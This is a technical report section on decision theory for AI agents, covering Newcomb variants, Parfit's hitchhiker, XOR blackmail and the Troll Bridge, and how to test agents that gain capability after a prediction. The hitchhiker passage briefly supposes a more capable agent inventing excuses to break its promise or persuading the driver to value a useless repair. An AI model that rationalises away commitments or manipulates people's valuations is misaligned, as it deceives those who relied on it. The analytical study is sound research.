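To test updatelessness, one can make box B transparent too. Suppose the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing the million. The agent looks and sees $1,000,000. Two-boxing now brings $1,001,000 for certain, so an updateful agent two-boxes whether it reasons causally or evidentially. The predictor expects this and usually leaves box B empty. With 99% accuracy, the two policies have these values before the agent looks:

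`leave box A if box B is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010`

`always take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000`

An updateless agent follows the first policy, which Schwarz considers irrational because an agent facing two full boxes gains $1,000 by taking both. He accepts that nearly all the agents he calls irrational leave with $1 million, while nearly all those he calls rational leave with $1,000. In his view, people who face different boxes because of how they are disposed to choose face different decisions, so their earnings don't show who chose better. A designer can leave that dispute open because they pick the agent's disposition before anyone fills the boxes.

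Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure in a more familiar setting. In the original version, from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises a great reward for a ride home, payable on arrival. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him. Both of them know this, so the driver leaves him in the desert for the night.

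Parfit considers the objection that the man could decide to keep his promise, because that would get him home. He answers that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The man would first have to become someone who sometimes acts against his own interest. Parfit concludes that, under a theory of pure self-interest, the man should become trustworthy if he could, but paying would still be irrational.

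The stakes are higher in later versions. In one, reproduced in the AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveler is dying of thirst, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading facial expressions. The fuller text in LessWrong's *Parfit's hitchhiker* adds that the driver wants $100 from a cash machine in town. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats death as a loss of $1,000,000. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that if the fare is $1,000 and the traveler values life at $1,000,000, the case closely resembles the transparent Newcomb problem. Arriving in town corresponds to seeing the million, and refusing to pay to taking the extra $1,000.

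Paying can be the better policy even if the driver is only slightly better than chance at reading faces. Suppose he rescues 61% of the travelers who would pay and 60% of those who would refuse. With Arbital's figures, being a payer is worth 0.61 × $999,000 = $609,390, and being a refuser is worth 0.60 × $1,000,000 = $600,000.

If the predictor or driver makes no mistakes, the results are:

| Problem | Updateful, causal | Updateful, evidential | Updateless (UDT) |
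|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | Takes both, gets $1,000 | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 |
| **Transparent boxes** | Takes both, gets $1,000 | Takes both, gets $1,000 | Takes one, gets $1,000,000 |
| **Hitchhiker** | Would refuse to pay, stays in the desert | Would refuse to pay, stays in the desert | Pays, gets the ride |

None of these problems requires the agent to become more capable between the forecast and the choice. The hitchhiker learns that he has reached town, and the agent with the transparent boxes learns what they hold, but a policy can list these observations in advance. A program that always one-boxes and always pays would get full marks without being able to reason. An updateless procedure that binds its later self to every early guess would also get full marks. To test how a procedure handles growing capability, a tester has to vary how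 much the agent can work out compared with the predictor.

### A predictor that knows as much as the agent

In the first of his *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant gives the predictor exactly the agent's own beliefs. The same obstacle causes the 5 and 10 problem, in which an agent keeps taking $5 instead of $10 because it never sees what taking the $10 would bring. Garrabrant shows that a single trader can keep the agent taking $5 forever if the trader starts with most of the money and bets all of it against the $10 every day.

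One reader suggested requiring the market to give every action some small probability, without making the agent take it. Another replied that bets on an untried action would still be void, so the agent has to actually explore.

Exploration solves the 5 and 10 problem and creates a new one. Suppose the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the market's price for "the agent takes the $5", and that 1% of the time it takes the less favored option at random. The market is the predictor here, and it cannot foresee the random choices:

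| The agent's habit | Market price | Taking the $5 brings | Taking the $10 brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always takes the $5 | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| Nearly always takes the $10 | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

Whichever option it usually takes, the agent finds that taking the $10 brings $5 more. It therefore learns to take the $10 and earns about $11 a round, when it could have earned about $104. Garrabrant explains that the agent can now take an action either because it looks best or as a random trial, and that the predictor can foresee only the first kind of choice. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it.

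If the predictor could foresee each random trial, as in predictable exploration, trying the $5 would earn $105 and trying the $10 would earn only $10, so the agent would learn to take the $5. A learning agent can therefore pass Newcomb's problem against a strong predictor but fail it, with the same payoffs, against one only as capable as itself.

### What learners can settle on

Garrabrant's agent is a special case of a more general result about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's environments, rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action.

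Bell and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example. Suppose a trial has a car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers cannot tell which. The trial may well favor careful driving. But if a company then sells thousands of careful cars, other drivers learn that these cars yield, and they start cutting in front of them. Bell and colleagues cite reports of drivers bullying timid cars in this way.

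In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor knows p but not the outcome of the random draw. It fills box B with probability p. One-boxing brings 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, and two-boxing brings 15 or 5. For any fixed p, two-boxing brings 5 more. But the average reward rises with p:

`p × 10p + (1 − p) × (15p + 5(1 − p)) = 5 + 5p`

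The best policy is therefore to always one-box, which yields an average of 10. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. Always one-boxing fails this condition, because an agent that the predictor expects to one-box would get 15 by two-boxing. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which yields an average of 5.

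Their main theorem assumes that, in the long run, a learner chooses the actions it rates highest, and that if its policy settles down, its ratings become accurate for that policy. Under these assumptions, any policy the learner settles on is strongly ratifiable, at least in the situations it meets infinitely often. If some other action were better under the final policy, the learner would eventually rate it higher and switch to it. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the learner can settle only on the worst policy.

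This conclusion doesn't apply to a learner that stops exploring, because its ratings have to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. Such a learner can settle on always taking any single action, including one-boxing. But it can also settle on a bad action, so its success would be luck.

A learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city it expects him to be in. Only an even random mixture is strongly ratifiable. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't adopt that mixture, so it keeps switching. Bell and colleagues prove that their environments always have a strongly ratifiable policy if rewards and events depend continuously on the agent's policy. They also construct a three-action problem that drives even a more gradual learner away from the only such policy. But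 when they changed the rewards in Death in Damascus so that the best mixture was two-thirds Aleppo, gradual learners found it reliably, provided they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

These results depend on a predictor that can't foresee random draws. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. They also cite earlier work in which learners rate whole policies instead of actions and come to prefer the one with the highest payoff. Policy selection similarly avoids the trap because it explores whole programs, and a stronger predictor can foresee which one it will try.

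Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, have since built a small learner on Kosoy's theory, which judges each policy by its worst case. They report that it chooses the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and outperforms agents that follow classical decision theories. Their workshop paper, which they call a proof of concept, covers only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. The results support judging whole policies, but the paper does not test an agent that gains ability after the forecast.

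Other work keeps causal decision theory and changes what the agent believes about itself. If the predictor forecasts by running a copy of the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the copy. If it is the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines how often such reasoning leads to the policy that was best in advance, and finds cases where it doesn't. In one case, the predictor runs a copy of the agent and puts $3 in a box that the copy doesn't take. If the agent and its copy can't randomise separately, they always do the same thing, and the best policy is to take no box. But an agent that thinks it may be the original prefers whichever box the copy is less likely to take, so it takes one. This reasoning also doesn't help against a predictor too weak to run a copy of the agent.

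### A predictor weaker than the agent

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has enough computing time to work out the predictor's forecast before it chooses. The philosopher Gary Drescher raised the problem, and Vladimir Slepnev gave it a formal version in 2011. With Newcomb's payoffs, an agent that re-decides computes whether box B is full and then takes both boxes, since the extra $1,000 is there either way. The predictor cannot run the agent's whole computation, but it can understand this simple argument, so it leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent too slow to compute the forecast might have got the million.

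*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* models this with agents that search for proofs. It uses two sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers, and ZFC, a stronger set theory that can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent looks first for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof of $1,000,000, then of $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor fills box B if it finds a proof that the agent will one-box.

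In the first case, the agent uses ZFC but can read proofs only up to some length, while the predictor uses Peano arithmetic and can search with no time limit. The agent can prove that the predictor's forecast will match its own action, whatever that is. It therefore proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and it one-boxes.

In the second case, the agent and the predictor swap methods. The agent can now follow the predictor's computation to the end, but its axioms are too weak to show that the predictor's proofs are sound. If it finds box B full, it proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If it finds the box empty, it proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. It two-boxes either way, the predictor proves this, and the agent gets $1,000. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* finds the same split between the two cases for idealised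 agents with devices that answer questions no computer can, so limits on proof length do not cause the failure.

A commenter observed that the second agent might be right to two-box, because it can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing leads to $0 rather than $1,000,000. The agent correctly computes that the box is empty but doesn't recognize that the way it decides is the reason.

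*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a version in which the agent and the predictor differ only in how long they run the same logical inductor. As in the earlier example with the $10 bonus, the result depends on when policy selection chooses its program. If it chooses early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Otherwise it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

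The best program depends on how the predictor turns its belief into money. Suppose it fills box B whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box. A program can then one-box 96% of the time, at moments the predictor can't foresee, and earn:

`$1,000,000 + 0.04 × $1,000 = $1,000,040`

Suppose instead that the predictor puts in $1,000,000 × p, where p is its probability that the agent will one-box. Each percentage point of two-boxing then costs the agent $10,000 and gains it $10, so the best program always one-boxes. A tester who sees an agent two-box in four rounds out of a hundred needs to know which predictor it faced, because against the first predictor the agent is playing almost perfectly. If it had explored more than 5% of the time in ways that predictor couldn't foresee, it would have lost the million in every round.

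A weak opponent can also use its weakness on purpose. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes another of Slepnev's games, in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the agent can predict her perfectly, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the best reply. An agent that committed to writing 5 before predicting her choice would get $5 if she understood its policy and wrote 5, but nothing if she wrote 9 anyway.

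### Planting flowers

In Demski's flower-planting problem, a creator runs an agent only if it predicts that the agent would plant flowers. Suppose existing is worth $100 to the agent and planting costs it $10. A policy of planting is worth $90, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing because the creator never runs an agent that would refuse. But an agent that takes its existence for granted considers only the $10 cost, so it refuses.

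The problem has the same structure as Agent Simulates Predictor, with the agent's existence in place of the money in box B. An agent using policy selection has to choose its program before it can tell that it exists. This is difficult because any input from a camera or keyboard may reveal its existence as surely as an axiom would.

Two testers could therefore run the same procedure on the same story and get opposite results if only one of them described the agent's body in the agent's axioms. Each tester has to state what the agent knows before it chooses a program, and the agent's measure of utility has to cover worlds in which the creator never runs the agent. Testers also have to count the agents that the creator rejects. If they looked only at running agents, they would find that all of them planted flowers and might conclude that every procedure passes.

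### A hitchhiker who becomes more capable

In all these problems, the best an agent can do with the abilities it gains later is to keep them from undermining an early choice. A procedure that discarded everything it learned after the prediction would get a perfect score. Testing whether the early agent gains from a stronger successor requires a problem with a payoff that only the successor can obtain.

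The following variant of the hitchhiker problem is new to this report. Rescue is worth $10,000 to the traveler. The driver reads faces perfectly and will give a ride only if he expects to receive something he values at $100. In the desert, the traveler can think of nothing to offer but cash. By the time they reach town, the traveler has become much more capable and can devise a repair to the driver's car that is worth $100 to the driver and costs the traveler $20.

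| Rule the traveler adopts in the desert | What happens | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Decide again in town | The driver foresees that he will get nothing and leaves | $0 |
| Pay $100 in cash | The traveler gets the ride and pays | $9,900 |
| Give the driver a benefit worth $100 to him, as cheaply as possible | The traveler gets the ride and makes the repair | $9,980 |

The usual hitchhiker problem distinguishes only the first rule from the other two. Here the third earns $80 more than the second, and all of that comes from what the later agent can work out. The early agent doesn't need to foresee the repair, or even to be sure that there will be one. Suppose the rule requires cash if no repair turns up, and that the later agent finds one with probability s. The rule is then worth:

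`$10,000 − $20s − $100(1 − s) = $9,900 + $80s`

This is never less than the value of promising cash, and it is $9,940 if the chance of finding a repair is one-half. The driver only has to understand the rule and doesn't need to foresee the repair, much as the weak predictor only has to follow the early choice of a program.

The rule must therefore fix what the driver receives but leave open how he receives it. Suppose the traveler instead resolves to give the driver "whatever turns out to be fair". In town, the later agent may reason that the driver was going there anyway and enjoyed the company, so a fair payment is nothing. An agent that has become capable enough to find a cheaper repair is also better at finding such excuses. If the driver sees a one-in-five chance of this and otherwise expects the repair, the promise is worth $80 to him and he drives away. The loose wording, which would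 have saved the traveler $4 on average, instead costs him $9,980.

Even a rule of giving the driver "a benefit worth $100 to him" can be exploited, because a very capable agent might talk him into valuing a useless repair. A driver who foresaw that would leave too. A safer rule specifies something that argument can't change, such as a repair that the local garage charges $100 for and that still works a month later.

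A tester can run the variant several times with the same early agent and a stronger later agent each time. If the payoff stays at $9,900, the agent keeps its promises but makes no use of its growing capability. If the payoff rises towards $9,980, the early agent is gaining from its successor. If it falls to zero once the later agent becomes good enough at arguing, the rule was too loose, and a test with a weaker successor would not have revealed the fault.

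## Testing with mathematical coins, blackmail letters and the Troll Bridge

The hitchhiker gained from his new abilities as long as he had worded his promise well. But becoming more capable can also harm an agent directly, when it works out the fact on which another party's offer depends or something about itself.

### Omega with a digit of π

Suppose Omega uses the parity of the millionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $100, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid if the digit had been odd. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an early and openly speculative post, credits a problem of this kind to Wei Dai. In that version, the agent can compute the digit once it has heard the offer, but it must choose a decision algorithm beforehand, when it can't. If it considers odd and even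 equally likely then, it will probably want an algorithm that pays despite a proof that the digit is odd.

An updateful agent computes the digit, finds that it is odd and refuses to pay. An updateless agent pays, because paying was worth $45 before the agent knew the digit. The arithmetic is the same as for the original coin, but a coin lands at a definite time, whereas the agent learns the digit whenever it has computed enough. If the digit is easy to compute, the agent has little time to form sensible beliefs before it must choose a policy.

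Policy selection pays only if the digit is still too hard for the inductor at step f(n), the stage at which the agent chooses its program. Suppose, for illustration, that after m steps the agent's estimate of what paying is worth may be wrong by up to $10,000/m in either direction. Just before it works out the digit, its position is:

| Step at which the agent works out the digit | Possible error | Estimated value of paying | Result |
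|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $2 | $43 to $47 | Pays |
| 200 | $50 | −$5 to $95 | May refuse |
| 20 | $500 | −$455 to $545 | Little better than chance |

Refusing is worth nothing, so the agent is sure to pay only if its error is below $45, which takes 223 steps. If it can work out a digit sooner than that, it must either choose while its beliefs are still unreliable or learn the answer and refuse. A slower f lets the agent handle easier digits, but the agent then makes its other decisions with cruder beliefs too.

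The date of the offer also matters. A comment under *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* contrasts digits with coins in games where Omega repeatedly asks for more money. The agent learns nothing relevant about a coin toss as time passes, but after 1,000 days it might have learned the digit in the ordinary course of its work. It would then refuse an offer first made after that point. Two testers who use the same digit can therefore get different answers if one introduces Omega on day 1 and the other on day 1,001.

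### A bit that the predictor lacks

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant's second obstacle isolates what goes wrong. In each round, the agent takes $5 or $10. It also learns a random bit, 0 or 1, that it could not have computed. The predictor is far more powerful than the agent in every other respect but won't learn the bit until much later. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a bonus of $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that the agent would take the $5 on a 0. With a predictor that makes no mistakes about the agent, the four policies earn:

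| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Take the $10 on 0 and the $5 on 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that chooses by the current prices of a logical inductor ends up taking the $10 almost every time. When the bit is 1, nothing it does can change what it would have done if the bit had been 0, so it takes the larger sum. When the bit is 0, it takes the $10 because no bonus is at stake.

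Exploration doesn't help, because an experiment with the $5 on a 0 only improves what the agent would have received on a 1, so the agent never sees the benefit. This is true even though Garrabrant made the predictor strong enough to foresee the agent's experiments, which removes the problem that exploration caused when the market itself was the predictor.

An agent that foresees taking the $10 either way would pay up to $47.50, before learning the bit, to bind itself to the best policy. Garrabrant considers this the more serious failure, because the agent prefers a different decision theory to its own. He also thinks such situations are common. People who want to be able to keep a secret may have to be evasive even when they have none, and much of poker consists of playing weak and strong hands the same way.

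A Bayesian agent could go back to its prior and choose a function from the bit to an action, but a logical inductor has no such prior. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* proposes a substitute for updatelessness that assumes a solution to the first obstacle, reasoning sanely about actions the agent doesn't take.

### Imagining that a digit is different

Garrabrant assumes that his predictor knows accurately what the agent would do if told the other bit. This assumption is much harder to accept for a digit of π. Omega can find out how an agent responds to heads by showing it heads, but if the millionth digit is even, there is no possible situation in which the agent correctly computes that it is odd.

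Universal inductors, which replace deduction with conditioning on mathematical facts, were supposed to give an agent the prior it lacked. In the construction that failed, the agent had two parts. One part carried out calculations and listed the results. The other chose a policy, a function from such lists to actions. It grouped the inductor's possible worlds by the policy the agent followed in each, then picked the policy with the highest average utility. This is the structure of UDT 1.1, with calculations in place of observations. The construction failed because, as explained earlier, an inductor conditioned on enough digits of π already predicts the distant ones.

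In Omega's game, such an agent appears to do better than an updateless one. Suppose it is 99% sure of the digit before it chooses a policy. With the usual stakes, a policy of paying on odd is worth:

`if the digit is probably odd: 0.01 × $100 − 0.99 × $10 = −$8.90`

`if the digit is probably even: 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $10 = $98.90`

The agent therefore refuses to pay when Omega will really ask for money, but is willing to pay when the request would come only in a situation Omega has made up. If Omega shows it a false digit, the agent can recognise that the digit is false and pay, knowing that the payment costs it nothing.

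Whether this works depends on how Omega tampers with the agent. An inductor's traders may compute π by well-known methods, by random sampling, in encrypted form or with programs that check themselves for errors. To fool all of them, Omega would have to falsify a great deal of other mathematics. Suppose the digit is even, and Omega alters only the calculations it can find. An agent that hides its calculations still believes that the digit is even, so it recognizes the deception, pays in the simulation and wins the $100. Another agent that reasons in the same way but computes openly comes to believe that the digit is odd, so it refuses to pay and wins nothing.

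Here the prize depends on how the agents compute, so the game is unfair in the sense that the tiling theorems exclude. The failure of universal inductors therefore raised a broader doubt about whether full logical updatelessness is worth wanting if nobody can properly define the impossible case. The partial kind that policy selection provides may be enough. The impossible case still has no proper definition, and according to a recent discussion under *Stop Doing Decision Theory Without Metaphysics*, there is no principled way to identify which part of an agent's computation corresponds to the digit.

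However, a reader gave a good answer to this doubt at the time. Suppose nobody can compute the digit today but everybody can tomorrow. Today, Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay if the digit turns out to be odd. Tomorrow, everyone computes the digit. If it is even, Omega awards the prize with the probability it estimated, and if it is odd, Omega asks for the money. At our stakes, an agent that will reliably pay still has an expected gain of $45 today, and Omega never has to simulate anything impossible. A tester can avoid the dispute by having Omega make its forecast before either party can know the digit.

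The doubters made a second point that survives this answer. An agent should often learn more before it commits. Suppose Omega asks for $1 on odd and pays $2 on even, and the agent can first look at a hint. Half the time the hint favors even, which then has a probability of 75%, and otherwise it favors odd just as strongly. Paying regardless of the hint is worth 50 cents on average. Paying only after a hint of even is worth:

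`0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625`

The agent gains by looking at the hint if Omega keeps the hint the same when it imagines the other parity. If Omega varies the hint too, the agent should choose its policy without looking. So an agent that can tell which intermediate results the other party holds fixed does best to learn all of them before choosing its policy.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) separates "all-upside" cases, in which an agent gains from updatelessness however the facts turn out, from "mixed-upside" cases like Omega's game, in which it pays in one case for a prize in another. The post proposes one mechanism that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another, such as policy selection, that gives a weaker guarantee for mixed-upside cases. An agent built this way could fail to pay Omega on an easy digit and still handle all-upside cases correctly.

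### A letter about termites

*Termite Dilemma* describes a greedy but absolutely honest predictor who writes to the owner of an apartment building. According to the letter, either the building already has termites or the owner will pay the predictor $1,000, but not both. An infestation would cost $1,000,000 to remove, and the predictor would not have caused it. This problem is usually called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". Yudkowsky objects to the name because "blackmail" normally means something else.

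The predictor sends the letter only if it is true. Suppose 1% of buildings have termites. An owner's policy then has these results:

| Policy | No termites | Termites | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, loses nothing | Letter comes, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

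The owner's policy determines when the letter comes but has no effect on whether there are termites, so an updateless owner refuses to pay. An updateful evidential owner decides after the letter arrives and treats paying as good news, since people who pay after getting this letter never have termites. This owner expects to lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, and so pays. The two agents choose differently here, although they earn the same in Newcomb's problem.

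The blackmail problem doesn't distinguish an updateless agent from a causal one, because both refuse to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the agents refuse for different reasons. A causal owner with termites thinks that if he had paid, the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there, and he would be $1,000 poorer. This implies that an infallible predictor would have been wrong. An owner who follows functional decision theory thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter.

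A tester who looked only at owners with letters would get the result backwards. Suppose 100 of 10,000 buildings have termites. If all the owners are payers, the 9,900 without termites receive letters, and each loses $1,000. If all are refusers, only the 100 with termites receive letters, and each loses $1,000,000. Payers therefore seem to do far better among owners with letters. Across all 10,000 buildings, however, payers lose $9.9 million more than refusers, because the termite damage is the same in both cases.

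If the probability of termites is p, refusing to pay saves $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, so it is the better policy for any p below 1. An early agent can therefore choose correctly even with a terrible estimate of p, as long as it understands what its policy affects. In Omega's game, by contrast, a crude estimate of the odds or of Omega's character could change the answer.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* adapts the problem to an agent that uses a logical inductor by adding the letter to the stream of proven statements from which the inductor learns. The predictor also runs a simulated agent that always receives the letter, and uses its response to decide whether to send the real letter. An agent that chooses its program before the letter arrives sees that the probability of disaster is the same under every program, so it learns to refuse. If it chose only after the letter arrived,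 it would be like the evidential owner, for whom paying looks like good news.

### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

An agent that reasons about mathematics can also reason about its own program, and this leads to failures even when there is no predictor. The simplest example is the 5 and 10 problem, in which an agent chooses between $5 and $10. In Garrabrant's version, a wealthy trader bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly, so the agent takes the $5 every day. Those bets are void unless the agent takes the $10, so the trader never loses money on them and the agent never learns that its belief about the $10 is false.

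Agents that rely on proofs can fall into the same trap. Suppose such an agent proves that it will take the $5. It can then prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because in formal logic a conditional is true whenever its condition is false. If the agent takes the $5 for this reason, it makes its starting point true, so the argument supports itself. *Troll Bridge*, whose results are due to Sam Eisenstat, calls arguments of this kind spurious proofs.

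The standard protection is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it. If its axioms are consistent, the agent can never prove that it will avoid an action, which blocks spurious proofs. Exploration extends the rule to probabilities. An agent that thinks it has less than a 1% chance of taking the $10 takes it, and the wealthy trader loses money. Policy selection also explores, so it learns to take the $10.

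Exploration is a crude solution. In this game, taking the $5 one time in a hundred costs the agent an average of 5 cents a round. But an agent that tries a dangerous action 1% of the time has a 63% chance of trying it at least once in a hundred rounds. Garrabrant points out that such exploration could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions.

Eisenstat noted, in reply to comments on Garrabrant's post, that this example has a milder fix. The payoffs are simple enough to prove, so an inductor whose probabilities were consistent with basic logic, and which gave probability 1 to everything already proven, would value the $10 correctly. He regards the example as a stand-in for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience, and for which it still seems to need experiments.

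### An agent that refuses to cross

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment. In the version Demski uses for policy selection, staying is worth 5, crossing safely is worth 10, and crossing when the troll blows up the bridge is worth 0.

A pessimistic agent will obviously do badly. If it starts out believing that crossing is dangerous, it crosses only as an experiment, and every experiment confirms its fear. The surprising claim is that an agent with good early beliefs also ends up refusing. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which earlier stopped agents that rely on proofs from trusting their successors. By this theorem, if an agent can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true", it can prove φ. Here φ is the statement "if I cross, I get 0". For a problem with a large enough number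 n, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that by step f(n), when the agent chooses its program, it has a proof of φ.
2. Suppose also that it crosses. Then either it is exploring, or the program it rated best told it to cross.
3. An inductor that has seen a proof of φ values crossing at about 0. Staying is worth 5, so the program it rated best told it to stay.
4. The agent must therefore be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
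5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if the agent crosses, it gets 0, which is φ. They relied on the supposition in step 1, so the result is "if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true".
6. The agent can follow this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove φ with no supposition at all.
7. Having proved φ, it values crossing at about 0 and stays, except when it explores.

The conclusion is true of the agent that reaches it, because that agent then crosses only as an experiment and gets 0 whenever it does. But if the agent had ignored the argument and crossed because crossing looked best, the troll would have left it alone.

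A slower f helps in Omega's game because a designer can keep f(n) below the effort needed to compute the digit. In the Troll Bridge, it only delays the point at which the agent stops crossing, because one general argument covers every large n. Suppose the agent finds that argument at step 1,000, which any f that keeps growing eventually reaches. If f is the cube root of n, the agent stops crossing at problem one billion. If f is the base-2 logarithm, it stops at about problem 10³⁰¹. The designer could stop f from growing, but then the agent would never choose its programs with better beliefs than it had at that point.

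Demski was fairly sure of this result but wrote that he had not checked the proof sketch in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it, asked for more care about what "large enough" means, and suggested considering a trader that begins with 90% of the market's wealth and tries hard to make the agent cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to 100% as soon as something is proven, a proof of φ would wipe out this trader, and step 3 would hold. He conceded that the gap between proof and belief might block the argument if the inductor merely comes to believe proven statements quickly.

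### Later versions and a way across

*Troll Bridge*, a fuller write-up, examines several kinds of agent. One kind acts only on what it can prove, and its troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while its axioms are inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying 0, and being blown up −10. This agent refuses to cross. Its refusal is understandable because it can't prove its own axioms consistent, but that should only leave it unsure whether the bridge is safe. Instead, it proves that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

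An agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove is certain that crossing would yield −10. If it instead gave the troll a 1% chance of acting, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Even if the loss from an explosion were only a millionth of a unit, the agent would be certain of that loss if it crossed, so it would prefer to stay and get 0. Demski and colleagues could avoid the Löbian obstacle to trust by having agents reason with probabilities, but that isn't enough in this problem.

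An agent that uses a logical inductor fails in the way most relevant to growth. According to *Troll Bridge*, it may cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. The write-up omits the derivation for this case. If the claim is right, a long record of success is weak evidence that such an agent will keep behaving well, because the failure depends on what the agent proves, not on what happens at the bridge.

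Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem. A learner that starts out optimistic about crossing keeps crossing, because it never looks for proofs about itself. A pessimistic one may never learn to cross, but that is because of its starting beliefs. Only agents that reason logically fail the Troll Bridge whatever their starting beliefs.

Some readers think the agent is right to refuse. One argued that to cross, the agent must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and hence that it is consistent, but only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. The reply was that an agent should work out where an action leads before asking whether only a mad agent would take it. A chess player who assumed that an unusual move was a sign of madness, and that the rest of the game would therefore go terribly, would reject the move without examining it. A later reply grants that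 cases like this may be rare and that the problem may be too hard. The problem matters mainly as a check on theories of how an agent should reason about actions it might not take.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) takes up Christiano's suggestion and finds a possible way for an agent to cross. It first confirms part of Demski's worry. An inductor probably fails if its price for a statement jumps to 100% as soon as the statement is proved. The standard kind appears able to fail too, because of a loophole in how it limits traders' bets. Once a statement has a proof, a trader who buys shares in it can't lose, so the trader is allowed to buy any number of them. A minor trader can then outbid all the others combined, including a rich one who wants the agent to cross. The same loophole undermines Garrabrant's construction for the 5 and 10 problem, since a proof that the $10 pays $10 would let a minor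 trader outbid the wealthy trader in his construction.

The post's remedy is to cap how many shares a trader can move in a day. In its version, crossing safely is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. A rich trader called the "enforcer" starts buying shares in a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents, and will spend its whole budget if necessary before the price reaches 50.5 cents. While its money lasts, crossing looks better than staying, so the agent crosses.

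Traders who want to stop the agent have to sell those shares for at most 51 cents, and each one pays $1 after a safe crossing. If one crossing in a hundred is an experiment, a seller's average result per share is:

`0.99 × (−$0.49) + 0.01 × $0.51 = −$0.48`

The sellers should go broke before the enforcer does. A proof of φ would then no longer be enough to make the agent stay, so step 3 of the argument fails. Without that step, Löb's theorem can't be applied, and the proof never appears.

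This result rests on an unproved conjecture that a gambler facing bad odds will very probably never catch up with a much richer opponent. It also assumes that news of safe crossings doesn't arrive systematically later than news of explosions. The modified market is no longer strictly a logical inductor, though according to the post it keeps all the useful properties proved for logical inductors. The post's author calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects the right one not to need exploration.

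Letting an agent doubt its own proofs is also odd if the agent is supposed to improve by calculating. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) looks for an agent that passes while fully accepting proofs. It mentions that an agent could pass more easily by evaluating each action with a separate account of what would happen if the agent took it, instead of treating the action as evidence. A designer would then have to supply that account. Demski had warned in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that talk of counterfactuals lets theorists claim almost anything, so they can build in whatever they already think the agent should conclude.

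## Assembling a set of tests and reading the results

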